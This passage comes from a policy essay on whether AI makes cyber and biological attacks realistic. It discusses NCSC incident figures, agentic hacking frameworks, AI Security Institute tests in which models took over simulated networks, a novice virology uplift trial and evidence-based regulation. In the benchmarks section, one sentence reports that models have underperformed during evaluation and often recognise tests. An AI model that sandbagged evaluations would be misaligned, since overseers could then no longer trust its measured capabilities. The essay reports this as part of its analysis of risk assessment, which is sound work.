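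Later reports make the general claim more credible without confirming this case. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* says that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI gave a similar warning. Neither agency sells AI models, and the NCSC deals with victims directly, so its account doesn't depend on what an AI company chooses to disclose.

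### Have attacks grown?

The attackers in the NCSC's account use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run ordinary hacking tools and use the results to select its next step. Developers built these frameworks for companies to test their own defences. Criminals now combine them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

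Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines. That shows they have spread widely, but the figure isn't a count of attackers, because legitimate testers use them too.

The NCSC's annual figures are less alarming. In the year to the end of August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, down from 429 and 204 the year before. The number of nationally significant incidents therefore fell by more than half in a year when AI became far better at hacking. Some of the fall may come from changes in how the centre classifies incidents or in who asks it for help, but the figures don't support the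 idea that AI had already caused a surge by last summer.

They also end the day before the period in which the NCSC noticed the rise. The NCSC has not published a figure for the rise or said how much damage the attacks did, beyond service downtime and compromised systems. Officials who expect AI attacks may also get better at recognising them, which would make the number appear to grow faster than it did.

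Even a well-measured increase in attacks wouldn't show how much of it came from better models. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, citing TechCrunch, notes that the rise coincided with the arrival of free frameworks anyone can download. A criminal who couldn't have built such a framework in 2025 can now install one, even if the model it uses is no better than last year's. Wars, the price of stolen data and the number of badly maintained systems also affect how many attacks there are.

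On November 27 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to some online services, and it later confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government hasn't identified the tools or finished its investigation. Benefit and pension payments continued as normal, and the department had no evidence that customers' data had been lost.

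### The case for calm

Sceptics can fairly say that defenders have the same tools as attackers and can use them first. Over two weeks, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its research platform for mistakes. AISI found and fixed a number of them, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Paul Chichester of the NCSC told Expert Insights that the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. Defenders also know their own systems and can test them every night without hiding.

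But organisations can't always fix the flaws they find. A hospital may have to keep an old scanner that its maker no longer updates, and a water company can't restart the computers that run its pumps whenever it likes. If AI helps a company remove 190 of its 200 weaknesses, an intruder may need only one of the ten that are left. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that can't. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites work by Potter and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues which suggests that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders.

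AI also cannot yet replace a security team. SecurityBrief reports that the security company Simbian tested leading models on real records of attacks and found that they fell well short when defending on their own. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, but the NCSC likewise expects automated defence to take time to mature. In the meantime, an agent that fails most of the time can still be useful to an attacker, while a defender whose agent misses one intrusion may lose the company's data.

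Defenders get a head start with the best models because companies keep those closed at first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lead at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Half a year is long enough for a well-run bank to improve its defences a lot, but not for a town council that takes three years to replace a computer system.

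Another reason for calm is that AI attackers mostly use old weaknesses. The NCSC says that none of the flaws exploited in the recent attacks was new, and that the tools gave criminals no ability they couldn't already have had. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* that AI hasn't created new kinds of attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or misuse of a genuine account. If so, precautions that companies already know about would stop most attacks, whether or not AI is involved.

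This is a good argument against despair, but the 88% supports it less than it seems to, because the figure doesn't separate new flaws from old ones. One of the four routes is breaking in through public-facing software, and an intruder could do that with a flaw that AI discovered yesterday.

Old weaknesses may also be why AI matters. Many organisations have survived for years with poor security because nobody bothered to attack them. At list prices, one long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with Claude or 8,400 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, so the attempts aren't equally dangerous. But an attacker who can make thousands of cheap attempts doesn't need a brilliant hacker if some of the targets have poor security.

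In 2025 there was good reason to complain that AI companies' claims were hard to check. The complaint is weaker now for claims about what their models can do, because AISI and Irregular have run their own tests and the results broadly agree with what the companies say. It still applies to claims about particular attacks, because the companies and the victims hold most of the evidence. The British government, for example, has published little more about the attack on its own department than Anthropic did about the spying it reported.

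### Three judgments from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models posed a low risk. Part of their argument is out of date, because the NCSC now describes attackers using such models to find and exploit weak points. As of 2026, AI agents have carried out attacks, which were only conjecture in 2023, and a model has taken over a simulated company network from start to finish.

Defenders still have better access to the best tools, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed, though their lead is shrinking. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would hold, but there is less evidence about this. No public test has pitted the newest models against a capable security team, and published counts of serious incidents don't show attackers succeeding more often. It is too early to say that the balance has shifted, but a 2024 judgment of low risk no longer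 deserves much confidence.

### Disruption or mass death?

Hackers could cut off electricity long before they had AI. In December 2015, an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia left more than 200,000 customers without power for several hours, until engineers restored it by hand. In 2024, criminals locked the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later linked the disruption to one patient's death. Attacks on infrastructure can therefore kill people, but neither of these was close to a catastrophe.

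There seems to be no public case of an AI-assisted attack that caused mass deaths or a lasting failure of power or water. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years, and the NCSC's annual review says AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in an extortion attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. An attack could fulfil either forecast while causing only a costly week of disruption to a water company's billing.

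The closest experimental evidence is Cooling Tower. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later version succeeded three times, which shows that a model can get through an undefended, simulated control system. This doesn't show that it could damage a real plant, where operators can shut machines down by hand, or many plants at once.

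Better hacking can help an attacker prevent repairs, but only to a limited extent. Engineers can rebuild a computer in days if they have a clean copy, but replacing a large power transformer can take a year or more. How long the damage lasts therefore depends largely on whether an attack can physically destroy equipment. The British tests don't show this because they measure control of computers.

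The risk also depends on who would want to cause such damage. A criminal gang that wants a ransom has to leave its victim able to pay and has good reason to avoid killing anyone. States have been able to attack power grids for years but have mostly held back, partly because they fear retaliation. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, most of the added harm in the next few years will be theft, extortion and disruption. A small group that wants mass casualties would be the exception, because AI might give it skills that until now only states and organised criminals have had.

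## What evidence would settle whether a misuse pathway is realistic?

A small group planning mass murder would try to hide it, and a government can't wait for the first successful attack to find out whether AI made it possible. Until one happens, the evidence has to come from opinions, tests and failed attempts. The table lists seven kinds of evidence on whether AI would enable a particular attack, from least to most direct.

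| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Which steps specialists think are hard, and where they disagree | Specialists may misjudge what beginners can do, and may share a mistake |
| Benchmarks | What a model knows, and whether it knows more than last year's | A score leaves out the user, the materials and the physical work |
| Written plans that experts grade | Whether people plan better with AI than without it | Nobody carries out the plan, so graders may miss a fatal error or condemn one that is easy to fix |
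| Randomized trials | How much AI changes a particular group's success at a particular task | Small trials miss real effects, and new models appear before the results do |
| Supervised attempts at a complete but harmless project | Whether a team can get through every step in sequence | A few attempts can't show how much AI contributed, and the harmless version may be easier |
| Records of real attempts | What attackers want and where they get stuck | Attackers who stay hidden leave no record, and few records show what AI contributed |
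| Intelligence held by states | Plans and abilities that attackers conceal | Informants may lie, and outsiders can't check |

Direct evidence can be unreliable. In 2003 the US government told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied heavily on one informant, who had made the story up. A careful trial with a harmless organism is more trustworthy than a secret report of that kind, even though the trial provides no evidence about anyone's intentions.

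Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the scholars Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. Such a disagreement between experts is still useful if it identifies the step on which they differ, because that step may be testable.

There are many records of real hacking attacks but very few of biological ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that even the hacking records rarely let analysts say with confidence that AI caused a trend. It adds that governments often classify what they know about biological weapons, particularly about other states' use of AI.

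Supervised attempts at harmless projects can test more than beginners' skills. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a standard procedure for assembling and copying DNA. The model proposed changes and revised them over several rounds of experiments. A demonstration like this can show that a model can produce useful ideas, but to measure uplift, researchers would also need similar scientists working on the same problem without it.

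### What a test score leaves out

For several years, benchmarks gave AI companies fairly clear evidence that the misuse pathway was not realistic, because a model that knew much less virology than the experts was unlikely to teach it well. In early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, argues in a post for METR that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk, because models now beat experts on most of them.

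A high benchmark score doesn't show that a misuse pathway is realistic, because a benchmark tests the quality of the answers, not what a person could do with them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares a high score to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't prove that you can drive.

Analysts can't correct for the problem by marking every score down, because the errors Bengio and colleagues describe run in both directions. A model may score too high because it saw the questions in training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice test, or too low because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it. Models have also underperformed during evaluation in some experiments, and they now often recognise a test. A low score is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, and a high score is still inconclusive.

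A test can include the user by asking people to write plans with a model's help, but someone then has to grade the plans. Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are reaching the point where they can't reliably judge what models produce. If a model proposes a method the grader has never seen, the grader may mark it as a mistake, and only an experiment could show whether the method works.

### How many volunteers does a trial need?

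A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because it counts how many people complete the work. But if few people succeed in either group, the trial needs a lot of volunteers. A common approximation for the number is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who would succeed without AI, and p₂ is the share who would succeed with it. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false positive if AI makes no difference, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are p₁ and p₂, known as 80% power.

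Suppose 6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 21% with AI. Each group would then need 7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.15² ≈ 77 people, or roughly 80. The number needed rises steeply as the difference between the two success rates shrinks.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 21% | About 80 |
| 6% | 16% | About 150 |
| 6% | 12% | About 350 |
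| 6.6% | 8.7% | About 2,500 |

The Active Site trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. That was about enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, which Righetti's post for METR gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. The groups were far too small to detect a doubling reliably. The last row shows the small gain that the researchers' statistical model suggested for the three core tasks. Detecting it would take 5,000 beginners, and no laboratory is likely to recruit that many.

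Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group succeeded, so two more successes with AI would have put the AI group ahead. About 13 of the 77 people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

The trial was still informative, because a large effect would probably have produced many more successes with AI. Applying a standard method to the published counts gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. Hong and colleagues give the interval as a ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI. The result counts strongly against a 15-point rise, but it doesn't exclude an increase from 6% to 12%, which would double the number of people who could do the work.

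Those limits apply only to the people and models in the trial. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 only on August 7, about two weeks before the end. A result from the summer of 2025 can't be used to predict how much a model from late 2026 would help.

The participants were also beginners at using AI for laboratory work, and users with more practice might have got more out of the same models. 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the failure. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

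*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers are studying the wrong people, because help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes first. This is plausible and a reason to run a different trial, but it doesn't show that experts gain more. A commenter adds that someone could steal a virus without being an expert, and a trial about making a virus can't measure that risk.

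Counting smaller achievements helps when the sample is small. About half to two-thirds of the participants kept cells alive through several generations, so a difference on that task is easier to detect. But keeping cells alive is a long way from making a virus, so the best trials also report the rarer outcomes that are closer to the danger.

### Predictions written down beforehand

After a surprising result, people tend to remember having expected it. The Forecasting Research Institute prevented this by asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it.

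| Who predicted | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, although they knew the work best. Their largest mistake was expecting almost a third of novices to succeed without AI. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to increase the success rate by a third in relative terms, while the superforecasters expected it to double. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists in general are bad at such forecasts.

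The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, it told them the trial result and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change is small for a result that surprised most of them, but it is reasonable, because the trial concerned novices and a laboratory accident or a state programme could cause an outbreak without them. The forecasters' answers also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may have come from imitation, since they had seen one another's predictions as well as the result.

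They then estimated the outbreak risk given different results in future trials. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They didn't expect such results soon, and predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### When the warning sign arrived early

An earlier survey shows why such promises to change one's mind need checking. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

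Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio compared o3 with teams of virologists, they found it had already happened by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the experts' conditional estimate should have concluded that the risk was about five times as high as they had thought.

Yet when the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters later that year, their median was again 0.3%. These were different people, so the comparison is rough, but the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the answer. Perhaps the first group had imagined that an AI able to pass the test could do much else too. When a model passed it without any visible change in the world, the test may have seemed less important, as can happen with thresholds that people choose while they look distant.

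A trial result makes a better threshold because a trial involves people doing the work. Righetti proposes a two-part threshold for an attack by an individual or a very small group: AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges that AI helps people write satisfactory plans for an attack.

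He then estimates the effect of crossing this threshold. He multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the shares who could make the virus, could get past the authorities and would try, then by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of deaths. In his model, crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar estimates, with the median rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

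Righetti's 90% range for the risk with such AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end is the same as his central estimate of the risk without it. A trial can replace one guess in the calculation with a measurement, but most of the uncertainty would remain even after a perfect trial, because no laboratory can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic.

The Active Site result is evidence against a 10-point rise from mid-2025 models, even on tasks that were easier than making influenza. Nobody should run the exact trial in Righetti's threshold with a dangerous strain, so researchers will have to keep using harmless substitutes. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents thought that success at the substitute tasks would strongly predict success with influenza, but that is another opinion no one has tested.

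### A programme of decisive tests

No single experiment could settle the question, but a series of them could shift a reasonable person's view a lot if everyone agreed beforehand on how to read the results. A government might publish something like the following before the tests began. The numbers are illustrative, and people who disagree about the danger should negotiate them before either side knows the outcome.

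| Test | Result that should raise concern | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices make a harmless virus, about 350 in each group | AI raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points | The 95% interval excludes a doubling |
| Trained biologists do a harmless project that is new to them, about 95 in each group | Success rises from 40% to 60% or more | The interval excludes a 20-point rise |
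| Teams attempt a complete harmless project, including setting up the laboratory | Teams with AI finish and similar teams without it don't | Both kinds of team stop at the same step |
| Hackers attack a simulated network with live defenders | Hackers with AI take over far more often than equally skilled hackers without it | Defenders who use AI stop both groups equally often |

The biologists' trial could be smaller because more of them would succeed and because it tests for a larger gain, but recruiting them would be harder. METR's post says that trials with expert teams also need a new measure of success, since nobody can grade original research against an established procedure. Righetti wants researchers to begin pilot studies now so that they don't have to invent the method in an emergency.

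In every test, some participants should use the newest models as released to the public, to show what an ordinary customer could do. Others should use the same models with the safeguards off, to show what might happen if someone stole the model or got round its filters. Both groups need enough practice with AI that a poor result can't be put down to inexperience. Every test also needs a comparison group that has the internet but no AI.

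The people who judge the results shouldn't work for an AI company or know which participants used AI. In the Active Site trial, the judges didn't know who had used it. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial's advisory board authorised publication and included a representative from each of two funders. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies created. The funders had no authority over the design, and the disappointing result for AI doesn't suggest that they interfered. But a trial meant to settle a public argument would be more convincing if nobody with a stake in the outcome helped decide whether to publish it.

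Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as which piece of advice enabled novices to complete a difficult step. The organisers could publish the methods, the number of successes and the predictions, and share the conversations with the models only with vetted reviewers. They should commit in advance to what they will publish. Otherwise, a company could withhold an embarrassing number by calling it sensitive, or a campaigner could claim that the frightening evidence was secret.

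People who can run an operation as complicated as the Active Site trial are harder to find than funding, according to METR's post. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

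Timing is a harder problem to solve. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a good trial takes months. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide, and using the benchmarks for each release in between. If a trial then found a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it controlled. He accepts that this won't work for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.

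He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Recent filters for questions about dangerous weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after an alarming result would have to leave the model open to misuse for those months or withdraw it.

### Who should have to produce the evidence?

Until such tests exist, governments have to make decisions with less evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier rules would have prevented.

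In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. That standard is sensible for a rule such as a ban on releasing open-weight models, which would be costly and hard to undo.

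In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a demand for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. AI companies know what went into their models, what went wrong during development and how the models did on internal tests. If outsiders must prove a danger before a law can make companies disclose this information, the outsiders may never get the proof. The paper cites legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because a lawyer might later use the documents in court.

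Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do (like a ban on a food ingredient), from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it (like a rule about nutrition labels). They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning independent risk assessments. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and Britain had adopted one.

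The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues mention that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though they complain that it didn't say what regulators should do about them. In 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group argued in the journal *Science* that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much a government may restrict before the evidence arrives.

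Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". But tobacco companies were disputing a large body of evidence about people who had already died. There are no deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic to study, and the largest trial so far found that AI gave novices no significant help. Someone who asks for more evidence may simply want to know whether the risk is real.

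The ozone layer is a better comparison because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that evidence includes modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases, as well as harm that has already happened. That is right, provided that people test a model's predictions where they can, since a simulation's results are still largely guesswork if it relies on a guess about the number of attackers.

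An absence of accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that the successes made engineers too confident. Nine safe flights can't establish that a vehicle is safe to fly a hundred times. Likewise, a few years without an AI-assisted epidemic would be unsurprising even if the yearly risk had risen to 1%.

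Process rules have weaknesses that their supporters tend to overlook. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for OpenAI but not for a university group that trains a large model. A report is also useful as evidence only if someone competent reads it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) warns of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying so much technical material that the regulator comes to depend on them. A law that required documents without paying for independent experts to examine them could increase that danger.

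### The cost of a false alarm

Even good trials will sometimes raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Suppose researchers test 100 proposed pathways, ten of them realistic. With 80% power, they would detect eight of the ten. The usual 5% error rate is split between wrongly finding that AI helps and wrongly finding that it hinders, so about 2.5% of the other 90 pathways, or two, would look dangerous by chance. About two of the ten alarms would therefore be false, and two realistic pathways would be missed. If fewer of the proposed pathways were realistic, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

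Repeating a trial would expose most of the false alarms, but it could take a year, and precautions taken in the meantime also harm people. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will also block some from people developing vaccines. Bengio and colleagues note that broad limits on hacking tools can slow the defenders who use the same methods to find flaws in their own systems. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whose treatment was delayed.

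A precaution that is easy to reverse needs less evidence than one that isn't. After one alarming trial, a company could reasonably restrict a model's most sensitive biological answers to verified scientists, then lift the restriction if a second trial found nothing. A permanent ban on a field of research would need much more evidence.

The same reasoning applies to releases. A company that wrongly judges a model safe can correct the mistake if it has kept control of the model, though not undo any harm already done, but it can't recall weights it has published. A developer that wants to take an irreversible step with a model far more capable than those already available should have to show that it is safe, because by the time critics could prove otherwise, it would be too late to act.
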